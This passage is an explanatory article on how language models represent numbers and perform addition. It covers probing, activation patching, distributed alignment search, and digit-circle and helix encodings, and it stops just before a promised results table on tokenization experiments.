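# How language models represent and compute with numbers: evidence from causal interventions

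## Arithmetic inside a language model and how a quantity is located there

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "27+35=", a capable model continues with "62", even without a calculator or written intermediate steps. The model learned to do this in training, which adjusted billions of numerical weights to improve its predictions, so whatever method it has for adding lies somewhere in those weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to recover such methods from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Addition is well suited to this work because the correct answers are known and schoolbook arithmetic suggests specific quantities to look for, namely the operands, the carry and the sum. Researchers mainly want to know whether a model calculates the sum from the operands or recalls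 stored answers. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change an activation and measure the effect on the answer, using models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download.

### From "27+35=" to "62"

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, so it splits "27+35=" into "27", "+", "35" and "=". Google's Gemma-2 models give each digit its own token, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues note in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. A Gemma-2 model therefore splits the same prompt into six tokens and predicts the answer in two steps, first "6" and then "2".

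At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector starts as a fixed entry for the token in question, so that "27" begins the same way in every prompt. It then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in a typical 7-billion-parameter model), and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

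h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. This running total is the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the components along the way, and anyone who edits the vector after layer 10 changes the input to everything in layers 11 and up.

The attention half of a layer consists of several dozen attention heads, which move information between positions. At "=", a head computes a "query" from the vector there and a "key" from the vector of each token so far, then scores each token by how well its key matches the query. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to one, applies a linear map to each token's vector, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the vector at "=". A head that puts most of its weight on "27" therefore copies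 information about 27 to the end of the prompt.

The other half, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result. In Llama models, a neuron computes two such values from the vector and multiplies them. In principle, a neuron at "=" could respond only when the operands' units digits sum to ten or more, and add a vector that represents the carry.

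The architecture limits where a sum can be represented. Attention heads read only the current and earlier positions (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so the vector at "27" is the same whether 35 or 350 follows, and no trace of the sum can exist before the token "35". The model computes its prediction from the last token's final vector alone, multiplying it by a matrix to get one score for every entry in the vocabulary (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). The information that determines "62" must therefore reach the "=" position by the last layer, and only attention can bring the operands there.

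### What a probe can and cannot show

The simplest way to look for a carry is to check whether the activations vary with it. Researchers run the model on many sums, record the vector at a chosen layer and position, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the carry from the recorded vectors. A linear probe computes its prediction as ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the recorded vector and W and b are learned in training. If the probe predicts well on sums outside its training data, the carry is decodable at that layer and position.

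A probe can decode information that has no effect on a network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i+j, i+j+k and k, and its output copies only the second. On the input 1, 2, 3 the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and setting the first unit to 100 leaves the output at 6. A probe on the first unit still recovers i+j perfectly for every input, so someone relying on the probe might wrongly conclude that the network first adds i and j and then adds k.

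A linear probe can recover the sum of two operands from a model's activations even if the model has not added them. If one direction in the vector at "=" encodes the size of the first operand and another encodes the size of the second, the probe can do the addition itself. Barez and colleagues describe the general problem as the difference between a property that is encoded in a representation and one that is merely computable from it. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. This control detects memorization by the probe, but not addition.

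A probe can also miss a location that the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count up to ten objects, and compared probes with direct interventions. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but replacing the activations of a single object's patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. This was one small image model tested on synthetic squares and rectangles, and its layers may not behave like Llama's, but the result shows that a weak probe does not rule a location out. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing parts of the activations that both the probe and the model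 relied on changed the output far more than removing parts that mattered only to the probe. Probes are still a quick way to find candidate locations, but showing that the model uses one requires an experiment that changes the activations there.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation from one prompt with an activation from another. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, such as "27+35=", and stores an activation. The experimenter then runs the model on a base prompt, such as "21+35=", and overwrites the activation at a chosen layer and position with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered state. If the answer moves from 56 toward 62, the patched activation carried information that affects the answer and differs between the prompts.

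Patching at either end of the network has a predictable result. Replacing the initial vector of "21" with that of "27" is equivalent to changing the prompt, and replacing the final vector at "=" directly substitutes the other prompt's answer. Patches between these ends are informative because mapping their effects by layer and position shows at which layers the relevant information leaves the operand's position and reaches the last token.

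Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used this procedure on questions such as "How much is n₁ plus n₂?", chiefly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They patched the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and measured its indirect effect,

IE = ½ [ (Q(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − Q(r′)) / Q(r′) ]

where r is the source's answer, r′ the base's answer, P a probability before the patch and Q the same probability after it. The measure grows when the patch makes the source's answer likelier and the base's answer less likely.

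A large effect does not show what information the block carried. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of prompts that share a result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. A block that carries operands should still have an effect, since the operands differ, while a block that carries only the sum should no longer have one. At the last token, the MLPs around layer 20 lost most of their effect and the attention blocks kept theirs, which fits attention delivering the operands and the MLPs producing the result. This inference depends on the choice of prompt pair, as do those from nearly every patching experiment on numbers. Patching whole blocks is still coarse. The prompts "21+35=" and "27+35=" differ in an operand, a units digit, the carry and the sum, and a patch that transfers all of these at once cannot show which one the model used.

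### Addition as a causal model

To test for a carry in particular, one must first say what a carry would do. A causal model does this by writing a candidate algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from others by a stated rule. Mueller and colleagues do so for the addition of two-digit numbers. For sums below 100, their model comes to three rules:

- carry = 1 if the two units digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0
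- units digit of the answer = sum of the two units digits, modulo 10
- tens digit of the answer = sum of the two tens digits + carry

For 21+35 the units digits add up to 6, so the carry is 0, the units digit is 6, the tens digit is 2+3+0 = 5, and the answer is 56. For 27+35 the units digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the units digit is 2, the tens digit is 2+3+1 = 6, and the answer is 62.

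An interchange intervention runs a computation on one input but sets one variable to the value it would have on another input, then recomputes everything that depends on that variable. For example, the addition algorithm can be run on 21+35 with the carry from 27+35. The units digit does not depend on the carry and stays at 6, while the tens digit becomes 2+3+1 = 6. The answer is 66, which is not the correct sum for either prompt. Geiger and colleagues give an example with three addends. If a model adds x and y first and then adds z, running it on 1, 2, 3 with the intermediate sum from 4, 5, 6 must produce 4+5+3 = 12.

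In the language model, the same intervention is a patch to only the part of the network that supposedly holds the carry. If the patched model answers "66" to "21+35=", that part behaved like the carry on this pair. An answer of 56 would mean that the patch had no effect, and 62 would mean that it transferred more than the carry. Mueller and colleagues work through the reverse case, in which 17+25 is patched from 30+47, which has no carry, and the predicted answer drops from 42 to 32. They had little success finding a place in the models they tested where this swap works.

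One pair of prompts is never enough to identify which quantity a patch transfers, and some pairs can't distinguish even the obvious candidates. The table gives the predicted answer to 21+35 for several quantities that a patch might transfer, using two different source prompts.

| Quantity taken from the source | Source 27+35 | Source 47+38 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | 66 | 66 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 66 | 86 |
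| Units digit of the answer | 52 | 55 |
| Sum of the units digits before carrying | 62 | 65 |
| First operand | 62 | 82 |
| Whole sum | 62 | 85 |

All six predictions differ when the source is 47+38, but with 27+35, a patch that moved the final tens digit would have the same effect as one that moved the carry.

Many causal models give the right answer to every sum, so accuracy alone can't show which one describes a language model's computation. Their predictions differ only under intervention. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) sets out five candidates for how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds three numbers. One keeps all three numbers separate, three each add a different pair first, and one adds all three at once.

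### Distributed alignment search

A causal model does not specify where in a vector of several thousand numbers the carry might be. Networks spread a quantity over many coordinates and use each coordinate for several quantities, so picking out one coordinate or a block of them usually fails to isolate the carry. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a two-unit example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their network decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when the two units add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1) the units hold −0.34 and 0.94; for (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the first input of (0, 1) with a 1 should give "true", but copying the first hidden unit from (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, hence "false". Undoing the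 rotation on both vectors, copying the first coordinate across and rotating back gives "true", because this changes the value along the direction that encodes the first input, which matches neither unit.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method they propose, finds such directions by training. In the notation that Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use for Llama-3.1-8B, with the names changed to fit, the intervention is

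h′ = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the vectors at the same layer and position in the two runs. The k columns of the matrix R have length one, are at right angles to one another, and span a small subspace of the residual stream. The product Rᵀh gives a vector's k coordinates in that subspace. The bracket is the source's coordinates minus the base's, and multiplying it by R converts this difference back into a vector in the residual stream. Adding that vector to h_base gives h′, which has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and matches h_base in every direction at right angles to it.

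Training changes only R, while the language model's weights and the causal model's rules stay fixed. For each pair of prompts the causal model supplies a target, such as 66 when the carry from 27+35 is placed into 21+35, and gradient descent adjusts R so that the patched language model gives that target a higher probability. The researcher still chooses the layer, the position and the number of dimensions k; for addition, Feucht and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 16. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed the need to choose k. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns a rotation of the whole vector and boundaries that mark which rotated coordinates belong to the variable. The boundaries start soft, so that a coordinate can be partly swapped, and sharpen during training until each coordinate is swapped fully or not at all. For a model with vectors of 4,096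 numbers, the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs for which the patched language model gives the same answer as the causal model under the matching intervention. An IIA of 1 would mean that the subspace behaved like the variable on every pair tested. How to interpret lower values depends on the pairs. Two random units digits produce a carry 45 percent of the time, so two random sums agree on the carry about half the time. On those pairs the causal model predicts the base's original answer, so a patch that does nothing would score about 0.5. Mueller and colleagues therefore include pairs for which the answer must change, and they discard prompts that the unpatched model gets wrong. Wu and colleagues report the IIA of a random rotation for comparison. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on whether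 a price fell between two bounds, and random rotations scored about 0.5 to 0.6. Causal models that checked the price against one or both bounds reached at least 0.85, which was the language model's own accuracy on the task. Two other causal models, one using the midpoint of the range and one treating the range as a single unit, peaked at about 0.72, which Wu and colleagues took as evidence against them.

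A subspace can get a perfect score and still be misidentified. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT, an older language model, that passed every swap test for the relation between two words ("dog" entails "mammal"). A second round of training then split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The subspace therefore held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. Similarly, a subspace that holds both operands of an addition, not yet added, would pass a swap test for the sum, because replacing both operands also produces the source's sum. Training R can also produce misleading results, since DAS raised IIA above chance in very wide networks with random weights.

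### Ablating, steering and swapping

Researchers also intervene in ways that need no source prompt. Ablation removes something. It can set a component's output to zero or to its average, or it can delete a single direction w from the vector:

h′ = h − (wᵀh / ‖w‖²) w

If removing a component makes the answers worse, the model needed that component, at least on those prompts. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may also have used a component whose removal leaves the answers unchanged, because another component may hold a copy of the same information. The pattern of errors is better evidence of what a component contributed than the drop in accuracy alone, since a model can fail at addition for many reasons. For example, suppose an ablation changed the answer to 27+35 from 62 to 52 but left 21+35 at 56, and did the same for other sums with and without a carry. This would be much clearer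 evidence that the component helps with carrying than a general fall in accuracy.

Steering adds a direction v to the vector h with strength α, so that h′ = h + αv. For the carry, v might be the average difference between the vectors of sums that carry and sums that do not. If adding αv changes the answer from 56 to 66, later layers respond to v as expected, but this does not show that the model itself sets the carry along v, or that it would normally do so at that strength. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward chosen sums, they scaled the encoded value to ten times its natural size. They note that needing such a large factor suggests these directions alone may not fully override the later computation.

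A swap is a stricter test than either, because it has to produce a particular answer for each pair of prompts, using values the model itself computed. When it succeeds across many well-chosen pairs, the subspace carries the variable in a form that later layers use, and the rest of the base prompt's computation continues with the swapped value. But a swap can create a combination of values that the model never normally produces, even when each value is natural. In the 21+35 example, the patched vector holds units digits that add up to 6 together with a carry of 1, which no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats such departures from a model's usual activations as a problem in their own right. A model that failed to answer "66" might have no separate carry, or it might have one and break down when the carry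 contradicts the digits.

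## How one number is encoded: lines, digit circles and helices

A model can use one rule for many sums if its starting vectors for numbers such as 27 and 35 follow an orderly pattern. With arbitrary vectors, it would have to learn every sum separately. Researchers have proposed three patterns. Numbers may lie along a line in order of size. Each decimal digit may have its own circle, like the wheels of a combination lock. Or a line and several circles may combine into a helix.

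### A line

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on 9,000 questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with 1,000 for each operand length from 2 to 10 digits. These models give each digit its own token, so the researchers recorded the vector at an operand's last digit. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict log₂(x) instead of x because the operands covered a wide range. "Linearly" in the title therefore refers to a logarithmic scale, on which 10, 100 and 1000 are evenly spaced.

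The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, and probes with a hidden layer of neurons did no better. But a probe that detected only the number of digits would also correlate almost perfectly, because length alone accounts for about 99 percent of the variance in log₂(x) when lengths run evenly from 2 to 10 digits. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, numbers of the same length do get similar predictions, and by layer 10 the predictions follow the individual values. The probes also did better on the real operands than on random numbers of the same length, so the vectors encode more than length. Still, at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1 percent of the operand. For 5678, a 1 percent error is more than 50, which is far too large for exact addition.

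To test whether the model uses such a direction, Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on four-digit sums. They took the direction from the probe for the model's answer, not from an operand probe, and added it to the residual stream at layers 14 to 19, starting at the last token. The answer rose in 73 percent of cases; for 2936+3519, it went from 6455 to 12515. Any increase counted as a success, so the experiment does not show that adding a given amount of the direction produces a given number.

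Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that a number is encoded as a single value on a line. While Mistral-7B computed 5678+1234, they replaced the layer-8 vector at one digit of 5678 with the vector from the same position in 9999. At the last digit, a probe can read the whole number 9999 from the new vector, so a model that relied on that value would have answered 11233. Mistral-7B answered 6913, which is 5679+1234. Replacing the vector at "6" gave 7212, which is 5978+1234. Each replacement changed the answer as if only that digit had become 9, even where the whole number was decodable.

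### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. For 132+238+324+139, which is 833, language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If a model added positions on a line, noise would mostly make its answers slightly too high or too low, so errors like 831 and 834 would be more common. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the errors had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in only one digit. It was wrong for 6 percent of pairs that differed in the units, 3 percent in the tens and 8 percent in the hundreds, so a gap of several hundred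 was no easier than a gap of less than ten.

They proposed that the model encodes each digit separately as a point on a circle. In base b, the digit t has the coordinates

circle_b(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

Each digit place has its own circle. In base 10, neighboring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle, and 9 is next to 0. For the number 375, the hundreds digit 3 is at 108 degrees, the tens digit 7 is at 252 and the units digit 5 is at 180. For each digit place, Levy and Geva trained a probe that maps the number's vector linearly to two coordinates. They used the coordinates to compute the angle and then the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

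Averaged over layers 3 and later, these probes got every digit right for 91 percent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Base 5 reached 67 and 72 percent, and no other base from 2 to 14 exceeded 16 percent. A single circle with 2,000 positions for the whole number gave the right answer less than 1 percent of the time. The two models gave nearly the same result, although Llama 3 8B has three-digit tokens and Mistral 7B has one token per digit, which might encourage an encoding by digits.

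The causal test used prompts such as "375+0=", for which Llama 3 8B normally repeats the number. At layer 3, Levy and Geva flipped the vector along the two directions of one digit's probe. This is a half-turn around the digit's circle, which should move the digit by five, so flipping the tens should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly right in 15 percent of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10 percent for the tens. In 47 to 50 percent of cases it was at least close, for example with the changed digit off by one. For comparison, they also moved the vector along a line toward a specific number, as Zhu and colleagues did, and this succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

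The circles clearly affect the output, but 10 to 15 percent is low if they are the main way the model stores digits. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also store the number in other forms, or that some of the information has moved from the number's token to other tokens before layer 3. In either case, later layers could still read the original number from somewhere else.

### A helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, all of which are single tokens in these models. After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 had components that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For 0 to 99, the direction along which the vectors varied most tracked the number almost linearly. The researchers therefore modeled the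 vector for a number a as

h = C B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values computed from a, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. Each column of the matrix C is a direction in the residual stream, and linear regression finds the columns that best reproduce the recorded vectors. The four circles share one line, but with only one circle the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a spring, because the point would move along the line as it went around the circle.

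On a circle with period T, the number a lies at 360a/T degrees, after subtracting any full turns. The number 27 is therefore at 180 degrees on the circle with period 2 (13.5 turns), 144 degrees with period 5 (5.4 turns), 252 degrees with period 10 (2.7 turns) and 97.2 degrees with period 100 (0.27 turns). The table compares 27 with two other numbers.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
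|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 97.2° |
| 28 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 100.8° |
| 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |

The numbers 27 and 28 are close together on the long circle but far apart on the short ones. 27 and 37 coincide on all three short circles, so only the long circle and the line separate them. A model that reads the units digit from the short circles needs only a rough idea of the size to identify the number. If it had only the line, it would need an extremely precise position. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that accounted for 99.7 percent of the variance, added pairs of numbers as positions on that line, and chose the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. They argue that the model adds by rotating the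 circles, like the hands of a clock.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they patched its reconstruction of the vector for a into the prompt a′+b, at a′, and measured how much the score of the answer a+b rose. They compared the helix with four alternatives:

- the real vector for a
- its first nine principal components, the directions along which the number vectors vary most
- the four circles without the line
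- a ninth-degree polynomial in a, which is a smooth curve with no built-in repetition

For addition and five other tasks, the table gives the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J as a percentage of the largest increase from the real vector.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
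| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix did better than the principal components and far better than the polynomial. This is a strong result because the helix replacement is computed only from the number a and the fitted matrix, while the principal components are taken from the real vector. The result also held when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix on 80 percent of the numbers and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the effect disappeared, so the flexibility of nine functions is not enough to produce it. Removing the helix directions from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

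The helix was less effective than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for x. It had just 68 percent of the real vector's effect when the task was to solve x − a = 0, even though the model only has to repeat a. It did no better than the polynomial on integer division. The vector for a number must therefore contain something the model uses in these tasks that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks.

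Some details of the fit also depend on the researchers' choices. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analyzed 360 numbers but not 361, although the period-2 feature mattered in the later patching experiments. They included period 100 partly because people count in tens. Periodic peaks are weak evidence in any case. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them even in the raw frequencies of number tokens in training text, and proved that a peak at period 10 does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover a number's last digit.

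*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that input embeddings for numbers are very similar across OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B departs from the usual wave pattern. In other models, embeddings that fit the pattern poorly were associated with some arithmetic errors, and moving them closer to the pattern improved accuracy. This is causal evidence for periodic features that does not depend on patching one prompt into another.

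### Logarithmic spacing

On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, so large numbers crowd together. Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm for practical reasons, so the success of their probes does not show that models space numbers this way. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) examined the spacing itself in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They gave six models prompts that end with a number to repeat, recorded the vector at the final "=" and projected it onto the first principal component. They compared the average positions of numbers around 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and estimated β, the ratio of each gap between these averages to the previous gap. A β of 10 means linear spacing, 1 means logarithmic spacing, and less than 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic.

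β ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is close to logarithmic and far from linear. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the component put the numbers in order only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.41, so its β of 1.14 means little. The result also depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead looked for the direction that best tracks the numbers themselves, β in the same models ranged from 1.15 to 14.87.

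Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between whole vectors, which avoided having to choose a direction. The study placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 in five sentences each, averaged the vectors for each number, and compared all 325 pairs. In the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where the pattern was clearest, the difference between the logarithms accounted for 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, while the difference between the numbers themselves accounted for 14 to 32 percent. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at every layer in the second half of this model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. This agrees with the work of Zhu and colleagues, whose probes predicted log₂(x), although Cacioli describes them as having found linear spacing and presents the new result as settling the conflict.

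These measurements provide little evidence about the digit circles. All the test numbers above 10 except 15 end in 0, so they would sit at the same point on a circle with period 10.

The title refers to Weber's law, the finding in psychology that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of what they are judging. Logarithmic spacing would produce this pattern if the noise were the same for all numbers. In animals and people, however, the noise in a representation of quantity grows in proportion to the quantity. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much a number's vector varies from one sentence to another in two Llama models and a Mistral model, and found that it varies less for larger numbers. The measure is rough because it uses only five sentences, but the decrease appeared at all 16 layers tested in each model. A causal test in the Weber's-law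 study also weakens the comparison with biological perception. Pushing Llama's vectors along the size direction affected comparisons mainly at an early layer, and hardly at all where the logarithmic spacing was clearest.

The spacing between numbers also jumps where the number of digits changes. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) examined six models and found that logarithmic distance fits better when an extra jump is added between 9 and 10. The improvement appeared at every layer tested and was much larger between 99 and 100. It also appeared in Llama 3, where 9 and 10 are both single tokens, so a change in the number of tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found a similar break in GPT-J, whose first principal component jumps at 100, and the bands in LLaMA-2-7B's first layer also follow the number of digits. What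 looks like an encoding of size in these vectors is therefore partly an encoding of the number of digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found the same mixture in models' own ratings of how similar two numbers are. The ratings follow both the logarithmic difference and the number of characters that would have to change, and the plain numerical difference fits them worse.

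One likely reason for the compression is that large numbers are rare in text. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers up to 10,000 in four collections of training text and measured the compression in nine models trained on them. Models compressed large numbers less when those numbers were more common in their training text, and models that compressed less were better at comparing numbers. Both findings are correlations, and the models may differ in other ways.

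### How far the three accounts agree

A helix contains most of what the other two accounts describe. The first entry of B(a) is a line, and the pair with period 10 is the same circle that Levy and Geva use for the units digit, so both put 27 at 252 degrees. If a model's vectors had this form, a linear probe would find the line, a circular probe would find the units digit, and the two results would be compatible. The directions also need not interfere with each other. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Math the direction separating odd from even digits is nearly perpendicular (88.8 degrees) to the direction of size. This finding describes the vectors for 1 to 9 and does not come from a causal test.

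Patching in a helix may have worked better than flipping a digit because it moves the line and all four circles to values that belong to one number. Flipping the tens circle of 375 changes one digit but can leave a separate encoding of the number's size near 375. Later layers would then receive conflicting information, which might be why so few flips gave exactly 325.

The accounts differ on the tens digit. On Levy and Geva's tens circle, all the numbers from 20 to 29 are at 72 degrees. On Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 100, they are spread from 72 to 104.4 degrees. High probe accuracy can't show which account is right, because a probe can learn to rotate Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle back by 16.2 degrees. This puts every number from 20 to 29 within 18 degrees of 72, so rounding gives the correct digit. The same rotation works for every other tens digit. Comparing the vectors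 for 20 and 29 would be a better test, since they are at the same point on Levy and Geva's circle and 32.4 degrees apart on Kantamneni and Tegmark's.

Studies also disagree about how numbers are spaced along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found nearly even spacing from 0 to 99, while Cacioli found logarithmic spacing from 1 to 1000. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that a logarithmic curve looks straight over a short range, but 1 to 99 is not short on a logarithmic scale, where 10 is halfway between 1 and 100. The studies used different models, layers and measures. The distance between two whole vectors includes the circles, whereas the position along one principal component mostly leaves them out.

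It is also unclear how much of the encoding is periodic. In GPT-J, the circles without the line had nearly the same effect on addition as the full helix (82 percent of the real vector's effect, compared with 86 percent), which suggests that the line adds little. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the line overlaps with the sine of period 100, so the long circle probably carries some of the size information. The periodic part may matter less in other models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace at the last token of Gemma4-12B-it in which a swap changes the answer. Swapping only the 11 directions closest to Fourier features had 23 percent of the effect of swapping the full subspace, compared with 84 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. This experiment concerns the answer the model is about to write, so it does not directly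 contradict the helix for operands. Tokenization may explain the gap between the two models, because Gemma4-12B-it writes its answers one digit at a time, while Llama-3.1-8B writes 62 as a single token.

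## How number tokenization shapes the encoding

A language model produces one token per forward pass (one run through all its layers), so how much of a sum it must finish in a single pass depends on how its tokenizer splits the answer. Given "347+231=", a model with three-digit tokens, such as Llama 3, Pythia or OLMo 2, reads four tokens and must produce "578" in one pass. A model with single-digit tokens, such as Mistral, Gemma 2 or Qwen 2, reads eight tokens and produces "5", "7" and "8" in three passes.

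A model with three-digit tokens has to compute all three digits of the answer by the last layer at "=", while a model with single-digit tokens has to compute only the first digit there and can work out the next one after the first has become part of its input. The first digit can still depend on the columns to its right. In 347+285=632, the first digit is 6 because the tens column carries, so the model has to compute that carry before it writes the tens digit. Pretrained models with single-digit tokens seem to look ahead by only about one digit.

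Tokenization also affects training, as Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. The training loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the correct answer is, say, 578, then with three-digit tokens 579 is as wrong as 123, whereas with single-digit tokens each digit has its own loss, so a model that gets the 5 and the 7 right is penalized only for the last digit. A random guess among the valid number tokens is right one time in 1,000 with three-digit tokens and one time in ten with single-digit tokens, although the chance of guessing the whole three-digit answer is one in 1,000 either way.

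### When the chunks do not line up

Three-digit tokens create a further problem for longer numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 versions of both models on sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. Writing the numbers with commas forced a split from the right, into 8, 302 and 080, and raised accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well. Adding tokens without changing how the digits were grouped did not help, so extra computation does not explain the improvement.

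Most of GPT-3.5's errors were on sums where the answer had more digits than either operand. With the usual tokenization, it got 8.25 percent of these right. Apart from a few answers of the wrong length, the wrong answers all had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

Singh and Strouse suspect that the cause is a mismatch between the token boundaries of the operands and the answer, which would make the fourth digit a weak point. In 8302080+3529456=11831536, for example, the first tokens of the operands are 830 and 352, which add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the next pair. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 goes into the next token, "315", whose other two digits come from a different pair of operand tokens. When the numbers are split from the right, each answer token lines up with one pair of operand tokens.

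Accuracy depended on how both the operands and the answer were split into tokens. When GPT-3.5 repeated the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped less. The study could not trace the errors to particular activations because the weights of these models are not public.

### Separating the input from the output

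A language model normally uses the same tokenizer for the prompt and the answer, so comparing models with different tokenizers can't show whether the tokenization of the operands or of the answer makes a difference. Baeumel and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch, with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, on sums of up to 999. They tokenized the operands and the answer independently, using either one token per digit or one token per number, and computed the loss only on the answer.

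The main experiment used numbers written backwards, so 347+231=578 became 743+132=875. The model therefore writes the units digit first, and each carry comes from a column it has already written. A repeat of the experiment used the usual digit order. The table gives the average accuracy of the best saved models in each condition, five for reversed digits and four for the usual order.

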